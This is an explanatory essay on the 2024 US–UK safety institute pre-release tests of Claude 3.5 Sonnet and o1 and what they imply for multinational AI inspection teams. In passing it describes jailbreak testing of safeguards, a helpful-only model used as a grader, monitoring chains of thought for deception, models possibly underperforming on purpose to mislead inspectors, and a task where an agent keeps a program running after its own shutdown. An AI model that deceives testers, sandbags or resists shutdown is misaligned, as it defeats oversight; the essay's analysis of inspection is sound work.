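# Joint US–UK Testing of AI Models Before Release as a Model for Multinational Inspection Teams

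## The two institutes, the two tests and the idea of an inspection team

In late 2024, two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested two AI models before their public release. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes measured how well the models performed in fields where skill could help someone do harm, such as biology and hacking. They gave each company their first findings before the release and later published a technical report on each model. Testing a model's capabilities or safeguards before release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

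Both models and their scores are now old, but the testing procedure is less dated. Staff from two governments examined the same unreleased product of a private company and compared methods as they worked. States that agreed to limit what AI models may do would need someone to do a similar job, probably with more governments involved and less goodwill.

### Two institutes that depended on consent

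The US and UK governments both announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The document also argued that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before release, according to its own list of announcements.

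They did so by invitation. The Independent reported at the close of the summit that the companies had agreed voluntarily to testing before launch, though Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, thought that "binding requirements" would probably have to follow. A few months later techUK (2024), the trade association of British technology companies, wrote that the institute was not a regulator and did not intend its evaluations to certify models as "safe" or "unsafe". The developer still decided whether to release a model.

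US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement science and technical standards. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and its task was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines. It too needed the companies' agreement. It got access to models through memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. So neither institute could stop a release or order a developer to hand over a model.

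### From the memorandum to the o1 report

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | The US and UK governments sign a memorandum of understanding on AI safety |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic releases the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after a test by UK AISI |
| 29 August 2024 | US AISI announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic releases the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
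| 19 November 2024 | The institutes publish their report on it |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 |
| 18 December 2024 | The institutes publish their report on o1 |
| 14 February 2025 | UK AISI becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US AISI becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |

Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, and Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, signed the memorandum. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its terms, which are modest. The institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the underlying methods, infrastructure and processes. They also intend to carry out at least one joint test "on a publicly accessible model", collaborate on research and "explore" exchanges of personnel. They will share information as far as national laws, regulations and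 contracts allow.

A publicly accessible model is one that outsiders can already use, so the governments had promised each other a practice test and had said nothing definite about unreleased products. NIST has described a pilot of this kind, in which the two institutes and their counterpart from Singapore ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had made openly available. The mention of contracts matters because a promise of confidentiality to a company could limit what an institute passed to its partner. UK AISI's announcement went further than the official summary, describing the deal as an agreement to share access to models and enable transfers of staff.

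From the beginning, the two governments also had the idea that a method agreed between two states might serve a larger group. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* committed them to similar arrangements with other countries. In UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan told the House of Commons that the institutes would work together on international standards for testing.

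The first practical result came within three months, though only one of the institutes did the testing. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, UK AISI tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with US AISI under the memorandum. Anthropic's own policy did not yet require its full set of internal tests, because the model was too small an advance on its predecessor by the company's measure of training effort. Anthropic tested the model anyway and also worked with outside evaluators.

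Until the August agreements, US AISI had no way of its own to access unreleased models. Each agreement set up a framework under which US AISI would receive a company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. US AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies "in close collaboration with its partners" at UK AISI. Both institutes could now access the same model at the same time.

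They did so first with the upgraded Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four areas of testing: biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the first three areas but not safeguards. Both evaluations were joint in a loose sense, since each institute ran its own tests and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. The Sonnet report was published four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 report thirteen days after. The institutes called both sets of findings preliminary.

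The Sonnet report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) dates the model's release to 22 October in its introduction and to 10 October in its description of the model. The later date is surely right, because it matches the date in the model's technical name and the one in NIST's summary. The slip does no harm in a research report, but in an inspection report the date and version identify the model the inspectors examined, and a host that disliked the findings could use the discrepancy to dispute them.

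### New names and changed missions

Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he focused the institute on risks with security implications, from chemical and biological weapons to cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence and intelligence parts of government. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". He repeated this to Parliament ten days later, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and added that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute's emphasis had narrowed, but it kept its department and its abbreviation.

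The American change was greater. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented it as a break with the use of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. CAISI stayed within NIST and kept the voluntary agreements with developers. It was to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with attention to "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones. The department also gave it new duties concerning other countries, which were to assess adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last duty is hard to reconcile with work on a multinational inspection team, whose members are supposed to serve all the parties to an agreement rather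 than defend the interests of one.

By the autumn of 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A guidance document of 16 October already used the name, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The fuller Spanish text in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* attributes this to two anonymous former officials, so it calls for some caution. Critics quoted there feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and funding.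 The centre's annual budget was 10 million dollars, about an eighth of the British institute's, and it had no permanent director.

Testing in the United States was still voluntary at that point. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of June 2026 that provides for government access to new models but expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November would require developers to submit the most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. If it passes, the US government will have a power that neither it nor the UK government had in 2024, though only within US borders.

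### Measuring a model and verifying an agreement

The 2024 tests were of two kinds. The first, capability tests, measured what a model could do. The institutes questioned the models, had experts watch them at work, and set them up as agents, connected to software tools and able to take many steps towards a goal. They then gave the same tasks to previously released reference models for comparison. For instance, US AISI reported that o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges, while the best reference model solved 35%.

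Safeguard testing checks whether a model refuses the requests it should refuse. Testers try jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get an answer that the safeguards should block, and judge how often they succeed. This requires deciding what counts as a harmful request. NIST acknowledged in its Sonnet summary that the decision is often subjective and that approaches differ between jurisdictions, including the United States and the United Kingdom. If two close allies define harmful requests differently, a larger group of states would have to agree on a written definition before its inspectors could score any results.

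Verification differs from testing in that it means establishing whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. If several states agreed to keep off the market any model that could solve more than half of a specified set of hacking problems, a score from a careful test would help them verify compliance, but most of the verification would remain to be done.

First, somebody has to set the limit that inspectors would apply. US AISI and UK AISI had no such limit, and they warned readers of their Sonnet report not to take the results as an indication that the model was safe or fit for release. The states would also want to know that the released model was the one tested. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did not establish this in their o1 report. The version they tested lacked some of the protective measures planned for the public one and had trouble using tools, and they declined to make claims about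 any other version. Finally, testing the model a developer submits shows nothing about the others on its servers, and a state bent on cheating would keep its forbidden model there.

The least obvious difficulty is that a test score shows the minimum a model can do under the test conditions, whereas a treaty limit concerns the maximum it can do. US AISI and UK AISI had little time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They expected users to find other techniques that would improve the model's performance. A high score could therefore be strong evidence of a breach, but a low score would be weak evidence of compliance, and weaker still if the host had a reason to make its model look less capable.

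None of this means the 2024 tests were done badly. The institutes set out to measure performance, and said so. Inspectors can also verify compliance without measuring performance. For example, an inspector can count the missiles at a base to check whether there are more than a treaty allows without knowing how accurately they fly.

### What an inspection team does

Chemical weapons inspections show how an inspection team usually works. A state declares its relevant chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an international body in The Hague that recruits inspectors from many member states. A team arrives with a written mandate, hears a briefing from the people who run the site, and compares the declaration with what it finds. The inspectors measure stocks, read records, question staff and, where the mandate allows, take samples. The host may cover equipment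 or close off part of a building to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, as long as it gives the inspectors another way to answer their question. Negotiators call this managed access. Before leaving, the team reviews its preliminary findings with the host, which can add its own comments to the record. The inspectors then report the facts to the organisation, and the member states decide whether anyone has broken the treaty.

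The 2024 tests partly resembled this routine. Outsiders gained access to something its owner would normally keep private, applied methods they had prepared in advance, showed the owner their findings and wrote a report. But no state had declared anything, nobody was obliged to grant access, and there was no rule to judge the findings against. Which parts of the 2024 procedure could a multinational team reuse to inspect AI models, and which would it have to develop itself?

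## Access to the models before release

The companies decided what the institutes could use and for how long. US AISI and UK AISI state in their reports on Sonnet and o1 that they had "a limited period of access" before release, but neither report gives the number of days.

During that period, the institutes accessed the models much as a business customer would. Their software sent the model a prompt and ran any command in its output on an isolated virtual computer, then sent back the result and waited for the next command. In describing this access, the institutes do not mention having the weights (the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that largely determine what it can do), seeing the training data, or learning how the companies were already using the models internally. A company may have refused to provide these, but the institutes may also not have asked, or may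 have received more than they were free to describe.

For o1, they also leave open whether they could read the model's reasoning. The model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2024) reported running an automated monitor over more than 100,000 of these chains to look for deception, which flagged 0.17% of the responses. Inspectors would want to read the chains too, because a model that underperforms on purpose may reveal this in its reasoning. The chains would not be conclusive evidence, however, because according to OpenAI it is an open research question whether they accurately reflect the model's thinking.

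US AISI and UK AISI also had to fix their tests within the limited period. For o1, they first tried the tests on a separate set of practice tasks and fixed the faults they found in the results. They then ran the full set, found that some faults remained, went back to the practice tasks and ran the full set again. An agreement that gave inspectors a fixed number of days would have to allow time for such repairs, or a team could spend most of its visit getting its software to work with an unfamiliar model.

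### A version of Sonnet that did not refuse

In the Sonnet test, US AISI also had access to a version of the new Sonnet that Anthropic never released. This "helpful-only" version tries to help with whatever the user asks and lacks the usual tendency to refuse harmful requests.

US AISI used the helpful-only version of Sonnet as a grader. After a jailbreak got an answer from the ordinary Sonnet, the helpful-only version read the request and the answer and scored the answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. An ordinary model might have refused to read the worst of this material. US AISI compared the grader's scores with those of its own staff on 50 examples. The appendix that describes the grader mentions no other use of the helpful-only model.

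When an ordinary model refuses to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered. A helpful-only version largely removes that doubt. If a treaty limited what models were able to do, inspectors would need such a version, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it.

Outsiders had already complained about the lack of such access. After UK AISI tested the first Sonnet in June 2024, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the institute had probably received only the shallowest kind. The critic reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper, and that it described its techniques for getting around refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence of what access UK AISI had in June,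 and by October US AISI did have a version without refusals. But the worry was sound, because testers with shallow access may fail to find a dangerous ability that users, with far more time, find later.

The grader also had a drawback, because the company under examination had built it. That is tolerable between partners who trust each other, but a state under inspection could supply a grader that marks leniently, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they were. A multinational team would do better to bring its own grader, or at least to have people score a random sample of the answers.

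### How the unfinished o1 affected the results

The early version of o1 was poor at calling tools and at formatting its output. These faults matter because an agent acts by writing commands in a fixed format, and a command that the software cannot read has no effect. US AISI's hacking tests limited each attempt to 100 messages, so every unreadable command used up part of the allowance. Both teams changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, so their scores reflect o1 with these changes. The teams wrote that a version better suited to tool use might have done better on many of the tests.

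This could have had a large effect on one of UK AISI's results. The institute gave the models tasks that required them to notice whether any of their tools were faulty. o1 succeeded in 24% of its attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview, an earlier version already open to the public. Yet o1 did better than o1-preview on all three levels of a test of web browsing and reasoning about the information found. The institutes do not explain the gap on the faulty-tools tasks. It might come from the pre-release version of o1's trouble with tools, a real weakness in o1, or both.

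UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities because of the short time available and other limits of the exercise. It had tried only one type of agent in its hacking tests and had not adapted it to individual tasks. It also inferred one of o1's abilities from tests of o1-preview, which could warn a user when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise on avoiding them. Since o1 was stronger at the automated tasks in this field, UK AISI judged that o1 could probably do the same. That is a fair inference in a research report, but inspectors could hardly use tests of one model to accuse a state of breaking a treaty with another.

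A model without all its safeguards may also answer dangerous questions more readily. This helps testers measure what the model can do, but they learn little about how well the safeguards in the released version will protect the public. The institutes give no reason for leaving safeguards out of the o1 test.

Timing is the underlying difficulty. If inspectors get a model early, they have time to adapt their tests, but the developer is still changing the model. If they wait for the final version, they may have only a few days to test it before release. An agreement could deal with this by giving inspectors access twice. The team would prepare its tests on an early version and take its official scores from the final one. If the developer later changed the model by more than an agreed amount, the team would be entitled to test it again. This would delay some releases, so companies would resist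 it.

### Matching the tested model to the released one

The institutes warn in both reports that an updated version of a model might give different results. They describe no independent check that the version they tested was the one the public received. They give the name under which Anthropic sold access to Sonnet, and such names for the older models they compared with o1, but none for o1 itself. They identify the model they tested as a version of o1 "released on Dec 5, 2024", but a page earlier they explain that it lacked protections planned for the public version.

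The companies did not clear this up. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* has one sentence in its introduction about the joint test of the new Sonnet. OpenAI wrote that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model". It also warned that the model's performance in actual use might differ slightly from the figures in its card, depending on "final parameters", among other things. Parameters are essentially the weights, so OpenAI was leaving itself room to change the model as well as the software around it.

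The simplest check is to repeat some of the tests after release, when anyone can use the model. In US AISI's hacking tests, o1 solved a cryptography puzzle called Permuted in all ten attempts, while the comparison models never solved it. If the public o1 had then failed the puzzle ten times in a row, the model or the way it was run would almost certainly have changed.

UK AISI ran something close to this check on Sonnet, apparently unintentionally. It tested the new Sonnet before release and then used the released version for comparison in the o1 test. The model scored 72% both times on the faulty-tools tasks. On a set of difficult server repairs, it scored 44% before release and 34% after, with a standard error of 14 points on the second score. These results are consistent with the two versions being the same model, but they do not prove it, because the institute changed parts of the test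 between the two runs and two slightly different models could produce scores this close.

A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would be far more exact. A program reads the whole file of weights and calculates a short code from it, 64 characters long in one common method. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even one of its billions of numbers gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code, or to work out the weights from the code. The inspectors could therefore record the fingerprint on the day of the test without copying the weights, which are a valuable company secret. After the release, they would have the program recalculate the fingerprint from the weights on the company's servers. If the two codes matched, the files would be identical.

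This leaves several ways to cheat or to be mistaken. The company could calculate the fingerprint from one file while a different model answered the inspectors' questions. The team would therefore need to tie the fingerprint to the machines that produced the answers, using either trusted hardware or inspectors in the room where the model was running. The fingerprint also covers only the weights, and the o1 reports don't make clear whether the missing protections were in the weights or outside them. The same weights can behave differently with new standing instructions, a weaker filter, better tools or more computing time for each answer, so the inspectors would have to record these settings too.

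Fingerprint checks can also raise false alarms. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the file and therefore its fingerprint, even if users would notice almost no difference. An agreement would need to list the permitted changes and require the host to show how it produced the new file from the old one.

### Managed access at a chemical plant

Chemical inspectors have to look for forbidden activity in buildings that also hold many legitimate secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem most fully in its rules for challenge inspections, in which a member state that suspects another of a violation requests a short-notice inspection of a particular site.

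1. The accusing state names the site and the concern. The host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border.
2. The host and the team settle the perimeter of the inspection. If the host objects to the one requested, it can propose another. Meanwhile the host has to record the vehicles leaving the site, and the inspectors take over the watch on the exits when they arrive.
3. The host briefs the team for up to three hours and can point out equipment, documents or areas that it regards as sensitive and unrelated to the concern.
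4. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see inside. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, or let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of entering all of them. It must give access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.
5. If the host withholds full access to something, it has to make every reasonable effort to answer the concern by another route.
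6. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

Some of this would carry over to AI quite easily. Instead of choosing rooms at random, inspectors could choose which servers should produce a fingerprint of their weights. A limit on chemical analysis could become a limit on test results, with inspectors learning whether a model passed an agreed threshold but not how it reached its answers. The duty to offer another route is especially useful, since a host that would not show its weights would have to propose another way to prove it had not swapped the model.

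Controlling the exits is a bigger problem. Inspectors can watch the gate for a forbidden chemical, which has to leave by road, but a company can copy a model to another country over a network, or delete it, during the hours it takes to negotiate the perimeter. An AI agreement would have to require the host to preserve its files and access records from the moment it received the request, and would need some way to detect violations.

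At a chemical plant, the host can usually cover a secret production line without covering the substance that inspectors are looking for, whereas an AI model's most valuable secret may be what they need to examine. Logging off the computers protects a chemical company's data without disrupting the inspection, but it would stop an AI inspection. The rules above have also had little use, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

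### Access in 2025 and 2026

Governments' access was still fragile two years after the joint tests. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* of reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with UK AISI before release, but had since dropped the request. These are second-hand accounts of private decisions, but if they are right, a record of successful testing between a company and a foreign institute was not enough to secure access once the company's own government objected.

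CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the American institute, by then called CAISSI, as part of the administration's arrangements for testing advanced models before release. Its testing therefore continued in some form while the partner institute's was in doubt.

Private evaluators were getting much deeper access than the institutes had described in 2024. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised something similar. On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its commitments as voluntary. At a meeting in December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according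 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Anthropic acted quickly on its promise. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work with access like that of an employee. The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

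Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French account of the terms, lists customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers and the models' architecture among the things the evaluators cannot see. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review. This is close to managed access, but Anthropic decides when to make exceptions, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges the host to look for a way around its restrictions.

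METR was the only group with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, describes two lower levels. At the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups at the middle level see more and can publish without permission.

OpenAI divided the work by subject. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, these firms may receive source code, training data, records from monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at stages of its training. They can also talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is to look for signs that models might covertly work against their developers'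 intentions, and to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire is to study models while they are still in training.

Access of this kind would have helped with several of the problems in the o1 test. Testers who can compare checkpoints and talk to the engineers are more likely to find out whether a fault in tool use is temporary, whether a model is underperforming on purpose, and what changed before the release. But these arrangements had barely begun by autumn 2026, so the evidence for them comes largely from the companies' own descriptions.

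Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted the parallel was imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison counted against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people would struggle just to read the internal documents. Krell works for a company that sells security services, but his point about numbers is hard to dismiss.

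Arms control offers a closer comparison. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The treaty allowed each side up to 30 inspectors. They watched the gate and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not enter the factory or read its documents. Votkinsk needed these checks because it still lawfully built another missile with a similar first stage. Thirty people could do the work because they only had to check whether banned missiles were leaving the plant.

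METR's six have far more to look at than the inspectors at Votkinsk did, and no single question to answer. They are also there at the company's invitation, whereas the treaty gave the Votkinsk inspectors a right to stay. The Votkinsk arrangement suggests giving a multinational team's resident inspectors a limited task, such as checking the fingerprint of every model a company puts into service, and bringing in a larger group of specialists when a model needs a full test.

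## How the two governments divided the testing

US AISI and UK AISI divided the testing in a way that required little of either. Each tested the model in every domain, mostly with tests the other did not use, and reported its own results.

### What "joint" meant

The institutes called both exercises joint, but NIST described the tests themselves as "separate but complementary". *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024), from the regulatory news service MLex, called the testing "parallel" and put "joint" in quotation marks. That is a fair description of how the tests were run. The institutes also advised each other on methods and interpretation, but they give hardly any examples, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the advice made.

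Each institute reported its findings under its own name. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI introduce each domain together, then describe their methods and results separately. They did not combine their scores. They came closest to a shared verdict in the summary of the o1 test, where NIST judged the model largely on a par with the reference models, except for some extra ability in cryptography challenges. The cryptography finding came only from US AISI's tests.

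When each team reports its own findings, readers know which team to ask if a test turns out to be faulty, and the other team's results still stand. But nobody was responsible for working out what the two sets of results showed together. The parties to an agreement would need a single account of the model, so they would have to assign someone to produce it.

### Who tested what

US AISI relied on published collections of tests. LAB-Bench has multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. Cybench takes its challenges from hacking competitions, in which players break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. In MLAgentBench, an agent tries to improve the quality or speed of another AI model. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests.

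UK AISI used both public and private tests. To test safeguards, it also used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents that it developed with Gray Swan AI, and GPQA, a set of difficult but harmless science questions. It used GPQA to check whether a jailbreak made the model less capable as well as more compliant.

| Model | Domain | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Biology | 1,166 LAB-Bench questions, from five of its eight sets | Findings not published |
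| Sonnet | Cyber | 40 Cybench challenges | 47 challenges (32 private, 15 public), three of them also probed by hand |
| Sonnet | Software and AI development | 9 MLAgentBench tasks | 14 families of tasks, including general reasoning |
| Sonnet | Safeguards | HarmBench requests in three categories, with four jailbreaks | HarmBench requests in the same three categories, 46 private queries about crime and self-harm, AgentHarm and GPQA |
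| o1 | Biology | The same five LAB-Bench sets, with 200 questions also asked without answer choices | Findings not published |
| o1 | Cyber | The same 40 challenges, with experts reading the transcripts | 47 challenges (32 private, 15 public) |
| o1 | Software and AI development | 9 MLAgentBench tasks, with results for 8 | 17 families of tasks |
| o1 | Safeguards | Not tested | Not tested |

The institutes used different kinds of tasks within the domains they shared. UK AISI sorted its hacking tasks by nine skills, from finding weaknesses in software to carrying out a long attack. US AISI noted that Cybench mainly tests two of the nine, finding weaknesses and exploiting them. In software, all of US AISI's tasks were about machine learning, but only two of UK AISI's task families were. Most of UK AISI's other families involved ordinary engineering, such as repairing a server, or general reasoning,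 such as answering questions using web pages.

The tests were therefore complementary, as NIST had called them. The drawback was that if UK AISI had made a mistake in scoring the server repairs, nothing in US AISI's work would have revealed it.

The institutes also used their experts differently. After the automated hacking tests of Sonnet, UK AISI's staff went back to three tasks the model had failed and gave it hints or corrected its steps to find out how much human help it needed. For o1, US AISI had specialists, including some from other agencies, read the model's attempts and judge how realistic the challenges were.

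The o1 report has two discrepancies in its test counts. US AISI and UK AISI write of 14 families of tasks in UK AISI's software and reasoning tests, but they give results for 17. The lower figure is probably left over from the Sonnet report, since UK AISI had added three families in the meantime. The two institutes also list nine MLAgentBench tasks for US AISI but leave one, on predicting house prices, out of the results and the average without saying why. A technical fault may well be the reason, but inspectors should have to account for every test they planned, including any they dropped. Otherwise a team could protect a friendly host by leaving out the tests on which the host's model looked most dangerous.

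### Public tests, private tests and tests from the industry

UK AISI mixed public and private hacking tasks because the two kinds have different advantages. Public tasks come with records of how human competitors did, which help testers judge how hard the tasks are. Private tasks can be closer to plausible misuse, and a model is less likely to have seen the answers during training.

Keeping the questions secret matters even more for inspectors, because a host that knew them could train its model to fail them. But other states cannot check a result from a test they have never seen. They could repeat a public test, though they would need the exact version used. US AISI, for example, fixed faults in some of the Cybench challenges, left out four of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench and rewrote the instructions for the rest.

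NIST describes UK AISI's software and reasoning tests as "privately developed", which is misleading. According to UK AISI's source list for the Sonnet test, all 14 families came from outside the institute. Eight came from METR, some from its private collection. Three came from GAIA, a public test of AI assistants, and two from a website of server problems.

The remaining family, the faulty-tools tasks, came from OpenAI, so UK AISI tested o1 partly on tasks that o1's developer had written and published. The model did badly on them, so there is no sign that OpenAI gained by this. But a state under inspection would have an advantage if inspectors used tests written by its companies, and an agreement should ban such tests or at least require inspectors to declare them.

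### What passed between the teams

The reports show that the teams shared some resources. US AISI adapted Cybench and MLAgentBench to run on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework for building and running evaluations. It also used UK AISI's list of hacking skills to explain what Cybench covered.

Two of the four jailbreaks that US AISI tried on Sonnet came from UK AISI. One was a private attack that UK AISI had developed against the older Sonnet, using a publicly known technique. The other was a public attack that it had slightly modified. Both institutes took their HarmBench requests from the same three categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities.

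The institutes' only clear overlap was the private jailbreak, which both report using on Sonnet with these kinds of requests. Readers could easily miss this because the institutes withheld the details of the jailbreaks to avoid helping attackers, and each used its own code names. The same attack is called "Attack 1B" in US AISI's part of the report and "Known Attack #1" in UK AISI's, and one line in a list connects the two names. A multinational team could keep a single confidential register of its attacks so that members would know when two results came from the same attack.

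All the transfers named in the reports went from the British institute to the American one. This is unsurprising, since UK AISI had begun testing unreleased models months before US AISI had access to any. US AISI may have given advice that the reports don't mention. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the April memorandum was meant to create an "interoperable" capability, and that the two governments had already held several joint exercises. Shared software is a good first step toward this, because it lets one team run a test written by the other. However, the institutes don't describe any test that both of them ran in the o1 exercise.

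### Three ways to divide an inspection

Suppose two equal-sized teams have to test a model in four domains, and one team needs three days for each domain. The two governments could divide the work in three ways.

Each team could test everything. Working side by side, they would take 12 days and produce two independent results in every domain. If one team's software was faulty, or one team was skewing its results to protect an ally, the results would probably disagree. This only works if the tests are much alike, because different results may just mean that one test was harder. It is also the most expensive arrangement, because the host has to support two sets of testers and every state has to find specialists in every domain, which smaller states may be unable to do.

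Each team could instead take two of the domains. The work would then take six days, and each state could send people in the fields where it was strongest. But neither team would check the other's work, so each state would have to trust the other's results in half the domains. Close allies might accept that, but rivals would not.

The states could instead form one mixed team, as the chemical weapons inspectorate does. With twice as many people on each domain, it might also finish in six days if its members agreed on the tests and software before they arrived. Falsifying a result would be difficult with colleagues from other states watching, but a mistake in the shared software could still go unnoticed because there would be no second result to compare. The members would also have to show each other their tests, and a state might refuse to bring its best private ones if a rival's inspectors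 could take them home.

The 2024 exercises come closest to having each team test everything. Having two teams in every domain took much of the effort that approach requires, but because their tests differed, the institutes could do little cross-checking. This was a sensible choice for research, because with limited time and a new model, two different hacking tests reveal more than the same test run twice. Repetition is worth more to inspectors, who have to convince governments that may distrust each other.

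The teams could check each other's results without doubling the work by dividing the domains between them and each repeating a random sample of the other's tests. For example, the team testing hacking might run the 40 Cybench challenges and report four of them wrongly, enough to shift the score by ten percentage points. A second team that repeated ten challenges chosen at random would have a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and repeating 20 would raise the chance to 95%.

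The second team would draw its sample only after the first had handed in its results. Discrepancies would usually be easy to recognise, because a model tends to perform consistently on a given challenge. For example, o1 solved most of the 40 challenges either in all ten attempts or in none. For the few that a model solved in only some attempts, the teams would have to allow for chance.

### What neither institute tested

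Repeating a test cannot make up for one that nobody thought to run. The two institutes left several gaps, many of which they acknowledged:

- **Hacking.** UK AISI did not assess three of the nine skills on its list: deceiving people to gain access, writing malicious software, and knowledge of the systems behind critical infrastructure. (Two of its tasks did touch on malicious software.) Its difficulty scale ran up to the skills of a well-resourced state, but it had no tasks at either of the two state levels. In the Sonnet test, it rated 29 of the 47 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little or no knowledge of security.
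- **Biology.** US AISI tested practical research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI may have covered this in its unpublished work. Neither institute reported a study of whether people do better in a laboratory with the model's help.
- **Chemical and nuclear weapons.** Neither was a domain of its own, although UK AISI lists chemical misuse among the risks it assesses. Some of the HarmBench requests concerned chemical weapons, but the institutes used them to see whether Sonnet would refuse, and did not measure what it knew.
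- **The model's own conduct.** The institutes describe no test of whether a model would deceive its testers or underperform on purpose. One of UK AISI's additions for o1 came close to the subject. The agent had to make sure that a program would go on working after the agent itself had been shut down, while an adversary tried to stop it. This measured whether o1 could do so when told to, and left open whether it would ever try unprompted.
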